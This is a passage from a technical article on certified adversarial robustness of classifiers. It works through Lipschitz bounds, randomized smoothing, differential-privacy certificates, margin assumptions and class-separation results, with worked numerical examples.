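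*LipNeXt* (2026), which scales Lipschitz networks to billions of parameters, lists such figures for earlier networks on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of small photographs. The last column below is the clean accuracy minus the certified accuracy at the largest budget.

| Network | Images | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 | Near threshold at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
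| AOL Large | CIFAR-10 | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% | 22.6% |
| BRONet | Tiny-ImageNet | 41.2% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.1% | 29.1% |
| LiResNet | Tiny-ImageNet | 40.9% | 26.2% | 15.7% | 8.9% | 32.0% |

BRONet and LiResNet have almost the same clean accuracy, but BRONet certifies about a third more images at the largest budget. AOL Large fails to certify about a third of the clean images it classifies correctly at the largest budget, whereas the other two fail to certify more than two thirds of theirs, though on a harder task.

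A lower clean error does not guarantee a lower certified error. AOL Large certifies more CIFAR-10 images at 108/255 than any of the LipNeXt networks in the comparison, but its clean accuracy is much lower, as is its certified accuracy at smaller budgets. In still larger LipNeXt networks, clean accuracy kept rising while certified accuracy fell, so the near-threshold share grew by more than the clean error shrank. The LipNeXt paper attributes this to overfitting on a small dataset. These figures are all averages over the classes, so they do not show which classes the near-threshold images belong to.

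### The same form in randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can look like a different kind of guarantee because its certificate involves probabilities instead of slopes. For more than two classes, Cohen and colleagues give the certified radius as

R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_A is the probability of the likeliest class under the noise and p_B that of the runner-up.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, derive this radius from a Lipschitz property. They prove that, with σΦ⁻¹(p_k) as the score of class k, a perturbation of size ε changes each score by at most ε, so a = ε and Δ = 2ε. The decision is therefore safe when the leading score exceeds the runner-up by more than 2ε. The radius R is half the difference between those two scores.

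The constant is 2 here because the proof bounds each score separately. With only two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A, so the two scores move by equal amounts in opposite directions. The radius then reduces to the σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A) given earlier, which is only 0.13 if σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.6. Cohen and colleagues prove that no larger radius follows from p_A and p_B alone, because for any longer perturbation, some base classifier with the same two probabilities changes its answer.

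With two classes, an input is certified at budget ε when the classifier gives its noisy copies the true label with probability above Φ(ε/σ). For σ = 0.5, the required probability is 84% at ε = 0.5 and 97.7% at ε = 1. The near-threshold share is the fraction of inputs whose probability lies between one half and the required value. For Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.5, the accuracies given earlier imply a near-threshold share of about 20% at ε = 1.

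Many implementations replace p_B with its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, instead of estimating it. Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, point out that this shrinks the radius, especially at high noise levels. Suppose σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.1, with the rest spread over other classes. The full formula gives a radius of 0.38, but the substitution gives 0.13. With the same classifier and a budget of 0.25, the image would count as certified under the full formula but as near the threshold under the substitution.

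The choice of score has a similar effect. Salman and colleagues also show that the smoothed probability p_k is itself Lipschitz. The constant they prove can be halved because a probability lies between 0 and 1, which gives a radius of about 1.25·σ·(p_A − p_B). With two classes, σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.6, the radius is 0.125, nearly the same as before. At p_A = 0.99 it is 0.61, compared with 1.16 using Φ⁻¹, and it can never exceed 0.63. Multiplying a score by a constant leaves every certificate unchanged, but applying the nonlinear function Φ⁻¹ can nearly double one. This is because the probability can change quickly around one half but only slowly near 1, and a single Lipschitz constant for the probability has to allow for the fastest change everywhere.

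The same theorem can give different error bounds for different networks. Salman and colleagues kept the certification procedure and network architectures of Cohen and colleagues, but trained on inputs found by attacking the smoothed classifier. For a given budget, Δ stayed the same. At a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy rose from 49% to 56% on ImageNet and from 43% to 58% on CIFAR-10. At a radius of 1, it rose from 22% to 38% on CIFAR-10. Each figure comes from the best of several models, so the noise levels may differ. They note that the gains come entirely from better base classifiers and not from a new certificate.

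### Differential privacy and the lead of the top score

An earlier certificate starts from a notion of stability developed for databases. A randomized computation is differentially private if changing one record barely changes the distribution of its output. Formally, the probability of any set of outputs on one database is at most e^κ times its probability on a neighbouring database, plus τ. (The usual symbols for κ and τ are ε and δ, which already have other meanings here.)

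*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) treats an image as the database and its pixels as the records. Its method, PixelDP, adds enough noise to the input or an early layer to satisfy differential privacy, with parameters κ and τ, for any two images within the perturbation budget of each other. Each class's score lies between 0 and 1, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score averaged over the noise. The paper proves that a perturbation within the budget can lower an average score from u to no less than (u − τ)/e^κ, or raise it from v to no more than e^κ·v + τ.

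This limits how far the scores can move, but it does not yet protect the label. The label is safe only if the lowest possible value of the top score is still above the highest possible value of every rival, which rearranges to

top score > e^(2κ) · runner-up + (1 + e^κ)·τ.

With κ = 0.5 and τ = 0.01, the top score must exceed 2.72 times the runner-up plus 0.026. An image with scores of 0.70 and 0.20 passes because its top score only has to exceed 0.57, while an image with scores of 0.55 and 0.30 fails because its top score would have to exceed 0.84. The privacy guarantee is identical for both images. Lecuyer and colleagues stress that their test has no failure probability, although privacy researchers often read τ as a small probability that the guarantee fails. In their test, a larger τ means that the top score needs a larger lead. Chance does enter when they estimate the average scores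 from a finite number of noisy runs, so they use confidence intervals to account for it.

If τ is 0, taking logarithms gives the familiar condition that the lead in log-scores must exceed 2κ, because each log-score can move by at most κ. With two classes whose scores add up to 1, and κ = 0.5, the true class needs an average score above 0.73, and the near-threshold share consists of the inputs whose average score for that class is between 0.5 and 0.73.

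Cohen and colleagues later showed that PixelDP's certificate is loose for Gaussian noise and that their own radius is much larger. Applying their formula to the same noisy classifier therefore moves inputs out of the near-threshold band and lowers the certified error without changing the robust error.

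## Margin assumptions that make the error bound useful

Computing the certified error exactly requires the margin distribution of each class. An evaluator usually has only a finite sample of margins, or a summary such as their mean, and so has to assume something about how many lie between 0 and Δ. The common assumptions follow, roughly from strongest to weakest. Each describes the margins of one class, and averaging the resulting bounds, weighted by the class priors, gives a bound for the whole classifier.

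If the margins in both classes are normally distributed with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and Δ = 0.5, the clean error is 2.3%, the near-threshold share is 4.4%, and the certified error is 6.7%.

### A hard margin

The strongest assumption is that every input of the class has a margin above some γ > Δ. No input of the class is then misclassified, with or without an attack. A weaker assumption allows errors but no margins between 0 and Δ, so the robust error equals the clean error. Normally distributed margins satisfy neither assumption.

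If the score is continuous, a gap in the margins requires a gap in the inputs. Any path from a harmful message to a harmless one passes through every score in between, so it must cross a region that contains no messages. *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers* (Audibert and Tsybakov, 2007) describes the same requirement for class probabilities. Audibert and Tsybakov expect an empty "corridor" between the two classes if the probability of a label varies smoothly with the input and is never close to one half.

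*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) assumes a hard margin in input distance, meaning that the best possible decision does not change within ε of any input, except on a set of probability zero. The paper proves that, under this assumption, training against perturbations does not reduce accuracy on unperturbed inputs if the training can choose among all classifiers. Without the assumption, the training can favour a classifier that is less accurate on those inputs.

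No finite sample can confirm a hard margin, where every input has a margin above γ, though a single counterexample refutes it. If none of 1,000 test inputs has a margin of γ or less, the true share of such inputs could still be as high as about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. That is often good enough, but it only supports assuming that few inputs are near the threshold, which is weaker than a hard margin.

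### A power law

A weaker assumption is that the near-threshold share shrinks at a known rate as the band narrows:

P(0 < M ≤ u) ≤ C·u^α for every u up to some u₀ ≥ Δ.

The certified error is then at most the clean error plus C·Δ^α. Halving Δ cuts the second term by half when α = 1, by three quarters when α = 2, and by about 29% when α = ½. When α = 0, the second term doesn't shrink with Δ. If the second term equals 1 at Δ = u₀, it can be written as (Δ/u₀)^α, which for Δ < u₀ approaches 0 as α grows, as under a hard margin.

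The assumption has to hold for every u, because any share at a single Δ can be written as C·Δ^α. It lets an evaluator measure the share in wide bands, which contain many inputs, and extrapolate to narrow ones. An evaluator can check the assumption by plotting the logarithm of the share against the logarithm of u, where a power law is a straight line with slope α. This check is weakest at small u, where the extrapolation is most needed, because the bands there contain few inputs.

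The exponent depends on the score as well as the data. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and are positive when x > 0. With the score x, the margin is |x| and the near-threshold share is u, so α = 1. The score x³ makes the same decisions, but its margin is |x|³ and its near-threshold share is u^(1/3), so α = ⅓. Its Lipschitz constant on this range is 3, so a budget of 0.01 gives Δ = 0.03 and a certified error of 31%, although the robust error is 1%. A low α can therefore come from a score that is flat around the threshold, even if few inputs are close to the decision boundary.

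### A bounded density near the threshold

If the margins have a density of at most B between 0 and Δ, the near-threshold share is at most B·Δ. This is a common way to justify a power law with α = 1.

In the normal example, the density rises from 0.054 at the threshold to 0.130 at a margin of 0.5. Taking B = 0.130 gives a share of at most 6.5% in the band, and adding the clean error of 2.3% gives a bound of 8.8%. This is higher than the exact value of 6.7% because the bound applies the band's highest density to the whole band. B only has to cover the density inside the band, and using the peak density of the whole distribution, 0.399, would raise the bound to 22%.

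The bounded-density assumption fails when many inputs have exactly the same margin. Suppose 3% of harmful messages are copies of one template with a margin of 0.2. Then no finite B bounds the density, and the near-threshold share is at least 3% for every Δ of 0.2 or more. A histogram with wide bins would hide this spike by spreading it across a bin. A histogram can therefore test a density bound only down to its bin width, and any finer claim requires assuming that the density is smooth.

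### A known mean and variance

Sometimes an evaluator knows only the mean μ and the variance σ² of a class's margins. If μ exceeds Δ, Cantelli's inequality gives

P(M ≤ Δ) ≤ σ²/(σ² + (μ − Δ)²).

By Markov's inequality, the probability that a non-negative quantity reaches a given level is at most its mean divided by that level. To prove Cantelli's bound, let Z = μ − M, which has mean 0 and variance σ², and let a = μ − Δ. If M ≤ Δ, then Z ≥ a, so (Z + c)² ≥ (a + c)² for any c ≥ 0. Since (Z + c)² has mean σ² + c², Markov's inequality gives P(M ≤ Δ) ≤ (σ² + c²)/(a + c)². Choosing c = σ²/a minimizes the right-hand side and gives the result.

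For the normal example, the bound is 1/(1 + 1.5²), or 30.8%. It is that high because it must hold for every distribution with the same mean and variance. One such distribution puts 30.8% of the inputs at a margin of exactly 0.5 and the rest at 2.67, so no better bound follows from the mean and variance alone.

| What the evaluator knows | Bound on the certified error |
|---|---|
| The full distribution | 6.7% (exact) |
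| The clean error and the highest density between 0 and 0.5 | 8.8% |
| The clean error and the highest density anywhere | 22.2% |
| The mean and variance | 30.8% |

As Δ approaches 0, the two density bounds approach the clean error of 2.3%, while Cantelli's bound only falls to 20%. Certifying an error of 1% with Cantelli's bound requires a mean margin almost 10 standard deviations above Δ, whereas 2.33 are enough if the margins are normally distributed. Cantelli's bound is still useful because it requires only the mean and variance of the margin, which are easy to estimate, although a few extreme margins can distort the estimated variance.

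In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) apply similar inequalities to random changes to a prompt, such as typos or a different layout. They compute each prompt's moments over its random variants and certify the prompt if its margin exceeds the expected shift plus an allowance for random variation. At most 10% of a certified prompt's variants should fail. They tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on classification tasks. With Chebyshev's inequality, a two-sided relative of Cantelli's that also uses the variance, they certified 8–9% of prompts against layout changes and 9–32% against changes to the text. With Hoeffding's inequality, which uses a quantity's range instead of its variance, they certified at most 12%.

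Much of the difficulty came from random changes lowering the average margin. If that drop is large, a small variance or Lipschitz constant is not enough to make the model robust. When Zhou and colleagues estimated the shift in the mean and subtracted it from the scores, the Chebyshev method certified 56% of one model's prompts against layout changes, up from 9%. The correction usually reduced accuracy somewhat on the original prompts. These results concern random changes, whereas an attacker would look for the rare variants that fail.

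### A small average loss

For a classifier that outputs probabilities, a low average loss already limits the number of small margins. Let p(x) be the probability that a two-class classifier gives to the true label, and let the loss be 1 − p(x). The classifier errs when the loss is at least ½. Suppose no perturbation within the budget changes p by more than Δ. The worst loss within the budget is then at most the original loss plus Δ, and Markov's inequality gives

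robust error ≤ 2·(mean loss + Δ).

The sum in brackets is the earlier bound on the expected robust error of a classifier that draws its label at random. Applying a threshold instead can double it. (The result also follows from the ramp bound with γ = ½.)

The inequality includes the margin implicitly, through the loss. With a threshold of ½, the margin M is p(x) − ½, which equals ½ minus the loss. A mean loss of 0.02 therefore gives a mean margin of 0.48. Because no margin can exceed 0.5, only a few inputs can have small margins; with more, the other inputs could not keep the mean at 0.48.

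A better bound comes from applying Markov's inequality before adding Δ. An input has M ≤ Δ exactly when its loss is at least ½ − Δ, so for Δ < ½,

certified error ≤ mean loss/(½ − Δ).

With a mean loss of 0.02 and Δ = 0.1, the first bound is 24% and the second is 5%. The second is at least as good whenever the first is below 100%. If the mean loss is 0, every input has a margin of ½ and the second bound is 0, while the first is still 2Δ.

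The same argument applies to cross-entropy, which is −log p(x). A margin of at most 0.1 means p(x) is at most 0.6, so the cross-entropy is at least 0.51. An average cross-entropy of 0.05 therefore limits the certified error at Δ = 0.1 to 9.8%. An evaluator can estimate either average from labelled data, separately for each class.

These bounds start from the loss on unperturbed inputs. Adversarial training instead minimises the worst loss within the perturbation budget. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) studies how closely that loss controls the robust error. Minimising this worst-case loss does not always minimise the robust error. For convex losses such as cross-entropy, it does so exactly when the classifier with the lowest robust error is essentially unique.

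### An average sensitivity instead of a maximum

So far, Δ has been a limit that holds at every input. *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2019) replaces it with an average. The classifier in that paper computes a random feature T from the input x, for example by adding noise to a hidden layer, and picks the label that T most often leads to. The margin is that label's probability minus the runner-up's.

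The sensitivity J(x) is the Fisher information of T at x, which is the average squared length of the gradient of log p(T | x) with respect to x. For a small perturbation of size ε, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new distributions of T is at most about ε²·J(x)/2. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most about ε·√J(x)/2, and the margin falls by at most twice that, ε·√J(x).

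If J(x) were the same everywhere, this would be an ordinary sensitivity bound. When we know only its average J, some inputs may be far more sensitive than others. Choose a cut-off c. A decision can change only if its margin is at most c or its sensitivity is high enough for the margin to fall by c. Markov's inequality limits the second group, which gives

P(the decision can change) ≤ P(margin ≤ c) + ε²·J/c²,

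apart from a remainder that shrinks faster than ε². Adding the clean error gives a bound on the robust error.

A larger cut-off shrinks the second term but includes more inputs in the first. Suppose the margins are spread evenly between 0 and 1, J = 1 and ε = 0.05. The best cut-off is then about 0.17, and the bound is 26%. If J(x) were known to equal 1 at every input, only inputs with margins up to 0.05 would be at risk, and the bound would be 5%. With a power law of exponent 1, the bound from the average grows as ε^(2/3) instead of in proportion to ε, so it is much weaker for small perturbations.

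J is harder to manipulate than a Lipschitz constant. Pensia and colleagues prove that applying a smooth invertible function to the feature leaves J unchanged, so rescaling cannot make a classifier look more stable. But because of its remainder term, the inequality isn't a certificate for a fixed ε without a bound on that remainder.

### The Mammen–Tsybakov condition

Statisticians also use the term "margin condition" for an assumption that involves no trained model. Let η(x) be the true probability that an input x has label 1. If label 1 means harmful and 60% of messages with a certain wording are harmful, η is 0.6 for that wording. The best classifier, called the Bayes classifier, predicts 1 when η(x) exceeds ½. It still errs on x with probability η(x) or 1 − η(x), whichever is smaller. A classifier's excess error is its error rate minus that of the Bayes classifier.

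The condition, named after Enno Mammen and Alexandre Tsybakov, is

P(0 < |η(X) − ½| ≤ t) ≤ C₀·t^α for every t > 0.

This condition resembles the power law for M, but it limits how often the two labels are almost equally likely. A model's scores can be close to the threshold even when every label is certain. In the earlier example with inputs (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), η is always 0 or 1, so the condition holds for any α, but the score based on the second coordinate has a near-threshold share of 100%. Conversely, an overconfident model can assign a probability of 0.99 to a message with η = 0.5.

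The condition is also harder to test than an assumption about M. An evaluator can compute M for any labelled input but cannot observe η, and most inputs have only one label. Estimating η near ½ requires several independent labels for each input or a model of how η varies.

The classical use of the condition concerns a score s that estimates η. Suppose |s(x) − η(x)| ≤ Δ for every x and the classifier thresholds s at ½. If it disagrees with the Bayes classifier at x, then s(x) and η(x) are on opposite sides of ½, so η(x) is within Δ of ½. At most a share C₀·Δ^α of inputs can meet that description (ties at exactly ½ cost nothing). Each disagreement raises the chance of an error from the smaller of η and 1 − η to the larger, an increase of 2·|η(x) − ½|, which is at most 2Δ. Multiplying the share by the cost gives

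excess error ≤ 2·C₀·Δ^(1+α).

Audibert and Tsybakov prove this result for what statisticians call plug-in classifiers. Without the margin condition, the same kind of argument gives only 2Δ.

Suppose x is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and η(x) = x. Then α = 1 and C₀ = 2, and the Bayes classifier errs on 25% of inputs. A score within 0.05 of η can lead to a different decision from the Bayes classifier's on 10% of inputs, but the formula limits the excess error to 1%, and an exact calculation gives at most 0.5%. These decisions add little error because they occur where the two labels are almost equally likely.

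A small excess error therefore doesn't imply that few decisions have changed. *Optimal exponential bounds on the accuracy of classification* (Pentacaput, 2018) shows that the margin condition holds exactly when any classifier that differs from the Bayes classifier on a share p of inputs has an excess error of at least a constant times p^((1+α)/α). In the example, this excess error is at least p²/2, so an excess error of 0.5% is compatible with changed decisions on a tenth of the inputs.

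### Adversaries with and without the label

In the plug-in result, Δ is an estimation error and the inputs are not perturbed. To apply the result to attacks, let the score be η itself and suppose that no perturbation within the budget changes η by more than Δ.

The first adversary sees x and knows η, but not the label. It can change the decision only where η(x) is within Δ of ½, and each change raises the probability of error at that x by at most 2Δ. By the same calculation as before, the excess error is at most 2·C₀·Δ^(1+α).

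An adversary who also knows the label can do much more damage. Suppose a permitted perturbation can move 100 inputs with η = 0.52 across the threshold. The classifier predicts 1 for all of them and is wrong on 48. Without the labels, the best attack is to flip all 100 decisions, which creates 52 errors and corrects 48, a net increase of four errors. An adversary with the labels flips only the 52 correct decisions, which makes all 100 wrong.

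In general, each input that can be flipped adds ½ + |η(x) − ½| to the error, which is never less than ½. The share of such inputs is still at most C₀·Δ^α (now counting ties), but the cost of each one no longer shrinks with Δ. The excess error is therefore of order Δ^α. In the example with η(x) = x, where every input within Δ of the boundary can be flipped, the exact increases over the error of 25% are:

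| Δ | Adversary without the label | Adversary with the label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 points | 5.25 points |
| 0.005 | 0.005 points | 0.5 points |

Reducing Δ tenfold shrinks the first increase a hundredfold but the second only tenfold. Each increase in the second column also equals the near-threshold share of M at that Δ, because robust error allows the perturbation to depend on the true label.

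Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) prove a general version for two labels in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*. For any classifier and any data distribution, the excess error under a label-aware attack is at most the ordinary excess error plus the share of inputs whose decision a perturbation can change, and at least half that sum.

The smaller order applies to random noise. Xing, Song and Cheng (2020), in *Predictive Power of Nearest Neighbors Algorithm under Random Perturbation*, study a nearest-neighbor classifier when each test input moves a distance ω in a random direction. If ω can change η by at most Δ, the noise causes excess error of order Δ^(1+α), and no method achieves a better order in general. They add that a worst-case perturbation changes only the constant. This is consistent with the larger order Δ^α because the attack they analyze doesn't use the label. As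 Zhang, Peng and Yang explain, it is derived from η and fixed independently of the trained classifier.

Which adversary is more realistic depends on why the label is uncertain. A person who writes a message usually knows whether it is meant to do harm, even if the filter can't determine this from the wording, and is therefore a label-aware adversary. Suggala and colleagues would object that a perturbation which moves an input across the Bayes boundary changes the best available answer, so a classifier that changes its output to match shouldn't be counted as making an adversarial error. Under their definition, the Bayes classifier has no adversarial errors. Their argument is convincing when the perturbation really changes what the input is, as when someone redraws a 3 as an 8, but weaker when the author of a harmful message merely makes it look more innocent.

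The Bayes classifier may not be the best defence against a label-aware adversary. Suppose η dips below ½ on a strip of width 0.05, falling and rising again with a slope of 1, and inputs are spread evenly with density 1. Ignoring the strip and predicting 1 throughout adds about 0.1 percentage points to the clean error. Following η avoids that increase but creates two boundaries. An adversary with a budget of 0.01 can move nearby inputs across them from either side, which adds about 2 points to the robust error.

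Zhang, Peng and Yang use such strips to show that, if η is Lipschitz and α = ½, the extra error of a classifier very close to the Bayes classifier can grow as √ε. A smoother classifier can keep it to order ε^(3/4). They also prove that, for a range of attack sizes, no method can achieve the best possible rates for clean and robust error at the same time.

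## How limiting sensitivity also limits the margins

A classifier's sensitivity bound Δ and its margins are linked, although the calculations so far treat them separately. A correct filter scores harmful messages above the threshold and harmless ones below it, and a score with a small Lipschitz constant cannot change much between two similar messages.

Let x be a harmful message and z a harmless one. Their margins are s(x) − t and t − s(z), and the threshold cancels when we add them:

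M(x) + M(z) = s(x) − s(z) ≤ L·‖x − z‖.

If the filter gets both messages right, their margins add up to at most L times the distance between the messages. Moving the threshold increases one margin and reduces the other by the same amount.

Suppose the messages are 1.4 apart, L = 1 and ε = 0.5. If the two margins are equal, each can be at most 0.7, which exceeds Δ = 0.5. Halving L reduces Δ to 0.25 but also reduces the largest equal margins to 0.35, so the certified radius is 0.7 in both cases.

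Halving L does help if the score was not already changing as fast as L allowed. If both margins are 0.3 at L = 1, neither message is certified. A score with L = 0.5 can still give both messages a margin of 0.3, which now exceeds Δ. A lower L therefore reduces the certified error only when the margins shrink proportionally less than L does. In *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) trained a small network on the MNIST handwritten digits with a penalty on the product of its layers' Lipschitz constants. The penalty enlarged the certified region at first, but stronger penalties reduced clean accuracy and eventually stopped enlarging the region.

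Certifying both messages requires each margin to exceed L·ε, so the messages must be more than 2ε apart, whatever the value of L. The same condition holds for a vector of logits, because the factor √2 appears in both the limit on the margins and the sensitivity bound.

The distance between harmful and harmless messages also gives a lower limit on the robust error of any classifier. Suppose the two classes are equally common and each harmful message is paired with a different harmless one. If a share q of the pairs are at most 2ε apart, the robust error is at least q/2, because the midpoint of each such pair is within ε of both messages and any decision there is wrong for one of them.

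The same pairing leads to a limit on average margins. The Wasserstein-1 distance W₁(P, Q) between the distribution P of harmful messages and the distribution Q of harmless ones is the smallest average distance between partners that any pairing can achieve. Formally, it is the infimum of the mean of ‖X − Z‖ over all joint distributions in which X has distribution P and Z has distribution Q. Averaging the inequality for x and z over the pairs gives

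mean harmful score − mean harmless score ≤ L·W₁(P, Q).

The left-hand side is the sum of the two classes' mean margins. If the classes are equally common, the overall mean margin is therefore at most L·W₁/2. Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality guarantees that some L-Lipschitz score reaches this limit.

A small L thus normally leads to small margins, which do not indicate a fragile classifier. In the earlier comparison of a ResNet-56 with a 1-Lipschitz network by Brau and colleagues, the ResNet's margin fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, an average of about 146 per unit of distance. A margin can fall by at most √2·L per unit, so the ResNet's L is at least 103. To put both networks on the same scale, we can divide the ResNet's scores by its L, which leaves a margin of at most 0.10. The 1-Lipschitz network's margin of 0.34 is more than three times as large, and its certified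 radius is about 0.24.

### How far apart the classes are

No classifier can certify two inputs with opposite labels at radius ε if they are closer than 2ε, so the distances between classes limit how much certification is possible. Huster and colleagues showed that large distances are also sufficient for certification, at least for a fixed set of inputs. Suppose any two inputs with opposite labels are more than c apart. Let the score be 1 at each positive input and fall linearly to 0 at a distance of c/2. Let it be −1 at each negative input and rise linearly to 0 at the same distance, and 0 everywhere else. The regions around positive and negative inputs don't overlap, so this score is well defined. Its slope is at most 2/c and every margin is 1, so every input has a certified radius of c/2.

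They then measured c on two image collections, choosing it so that 95% of the images are at least c away from the nearest image of another class.

| Norm | MNIST: c | MNIST: radius c/2 | CIFAR-10: c | CIFAR-10: radius c/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute changes | 29.4 | 14.7 | 170.8 | 85.4 |
| Euclidean | 4.06 | 2.03 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| Maximum | 0.980 | 0.490 | 0.392 | 0.196 |

A score therefore exists that certifies 95% of these CIFAR-10 images at a Euclidean radius of 2.29. The AOL Large network discussed earlier certifies 49% of CIFAR-10 test images at a radius of 108/255, or about 0.42.

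The comparison favors the constructed score, which is 0 at any new image that is not within c/2 of a known one. Huster and colleagues expect this score to generalize poorly.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) applies the argument to whole classes instead of a fixed list of images. It calls a data distribution r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. For two classes, the score used earlier to fit arbitrary labels can be adapted by measuring the distances to every input that could occur in a class and dividing by r. This score has a Lipschitz constant of 1/r and a margin of at least 1 at every such input, so it is correct within a radius of r around each one.

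Yang and colleagues used the maximum norm to measure the separation of four image collections. These include SVHN, which consists of photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of ImageNet's categories.

| Images | Usual budget ε | Required separation 2ε | Closest training images of different classes | Closest test and training images of different classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
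| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Every dataset passes, although the figures exclude three of SVHN's 73,257 training images and a few duplicates and very noisy images from Restricted ImageNet. Yang and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict on these images. They also cite work on optimal transport, the theory behind W₁, in which the lower limit on robust error is zero for the usual budgets. They attribute the gap between theory and practice to the training methods. The three most robust methods they tested were much less accurate on test images than on training images. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, reduced this difference for two of them.

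A finite sample can overstate the distance between two classes, since collecting more images can only reduce the smallest distance. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem applies to whole distributions, while they measured only samples, but they point out that close pairs are at least too rare to appear in the test sets.

Even when classes are separated, an image's nearest neighbour can have a different label. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) describes data as misaligned when a sample is closer to a sample of another class than to its own class. The classes can still be far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist, but simply copying the nearest neighbour's label will not produce one.

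Outside image datasets, even separation is less reliable. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) measured separation in 13 datasets and found eight fully separated. In the other five, some examples had nearly identical features but different labels, and between 68% and 97% of the data was separated. After at most 17% of the points were removed, 11 of the 13 datasets were separated with r of at least 0.00001, but that threshold allows for almost no perturbation.

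Even when a robust classifier exists, finding it may take far more data than finding an accurate one. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) proves this for a family of data that a linear classifier can separate robustly. The number of examples needed for robustness grows in proportion to the number of input dimensions, while the number needed for accuracy does not depend on the dimension.

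### Two obstacles identified in 2018

Huster and colleagues also asked how much of the available margin a network can use if its Lipschitz constant is calculated by multiplying the layers' constants. They worked in the maximum norm, where a linear layer's constant is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of its matrix. Their example was the function |x|, which has a true constant of 1 and which a ReLU network can compute as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer has a constant of 1, but the output layer adds two units and so has a constant of 2, making the product 2.

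No other stack of linear and ReLU layers does better. To prove this, Huster and colleagues add the total change in a function's slope along a line to the absolute slopes at the two far ends. For a straight line of slope w, the sum is 2|w|. Applying a ReLU never increases the sum, and a linear layer multiplies it by at most the layer's constant. The sum for a network whose constants multiply to k is therefore at most 2k. For |x|, the slope changes by 2 and has size 1 at both ends, so the sum is 4 and k must be at least 2.

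This can make certificates much smaller. For example, if 11 inputs lie on a line, 2 apart, with alternating labels, a zigzag score with slopes of 1 and −1 gives every input a margin of 1 and a certified radius of 1. If a network gives every input a margin of at least m, its slope must alternate between m or more and −m or less across the 10 gaps. The sum is then at least 20m, so m is at most k/10 and the smallest certified radius computed from k is at most 0.1. Training cannot remove this tenfold loss, because it comes from how the layer-by-layer method calculates L.

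Huster and colleagues extend their limit to the Euclidean norm in one line, but they assume that a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its largest row sum. A column of two ones is a counterexample, with a spectral norm of √2 and a largest row sum of 1. Their proof therefore covers only the maximum norm.

Later architectures overcame this obstacle. Brau and colleagues recount that networks that sort their values in groups instead of applying ReLU can approximate any Lipschitz function in the maximum norm. A 2025 result shows that 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, can approximate any 1-Lipschitz score on a closed and bounded set of inputs. Both results concern a single score, and Brau and colleagues know of no general result for vectors of logits.

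Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, derived a limit on margins that applies to every architecture if a smooth generator produces all the images from vectors of independent standard normal numbers. Suppose the distance between two images is at most G times the distance between their vectors, and a classifier assigns each of two labels to half of the images. Of all the boundaries that divide a normal distribution in half, a flat one has the smallest share of the distribution within a given distance a. That share is 2Φ(a) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. At least that share of images is therefore within G·a of an image with the other label.

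For a = 2, the share is 95%. The typical length of z is about √d, so a distance of 2 is a fifth of that length when d = 100 and a fiftieth when d = 10,000. Certified radii cannot exceed the distance to the decision boundary, so the theorem also limits M/L.

Using a generator trained on CIFAR-10, Fawzi and colleagues calculated that perturbations of at most 10% of the typical image norm can change any classifier's prediction on a quarter of the images. For SVHN, the bound was 36% of the norm. Networks of the time were much less robust than these limits allow. On CIFAR-10, perturbations of 0.2% of the norm had the same effect on an adversarially trained network, and 0.02% was enough for an ordinary one.

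Assuming a smooth generator also conflicts with r-separation. A continuous generator produces a connected set of images, which leaves no gap between the classes. Fawzi and colleagues also allow generators that jump, such as those with a different function for each class, but their limit then gives no information about perturbations smaller than the jump. Which result applies to real photographs depends on whether some photographs form a gradual transition between categories, and how common they are.

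### The largest mean gap can give an error near one half

W₁ limits the mean margin. Béthune and colleagues call the score that reaches this limit optimally robust, because it maximizes the average certified radius, with errors counted as negative. They also prove that this score can be a very poor classifier, even if the classes don't overlap.

In the proof, inputs lie on a line. Suppose 20 harmless messages are at 0, 4, 8, …, 76 and 20 harmful ones are at 3, 7, 11, …, 79. The pairing with the smallest average distance matches each harmless message with the harmful one 3 units to its right, so W₁ = 3. A 1-Lipschitz score can have a gap of 3 between the classes' mean scores only if it rises by exactly 3 within every pair.

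The distance from each harmful message to the next harmless one is 1, so the score can fall by at most 1 between them before it has to rise by 3 again. The score therefore rises by at least 2 from each pair to the next, so a single threshold cannot separate the classes, which alternate along the line.

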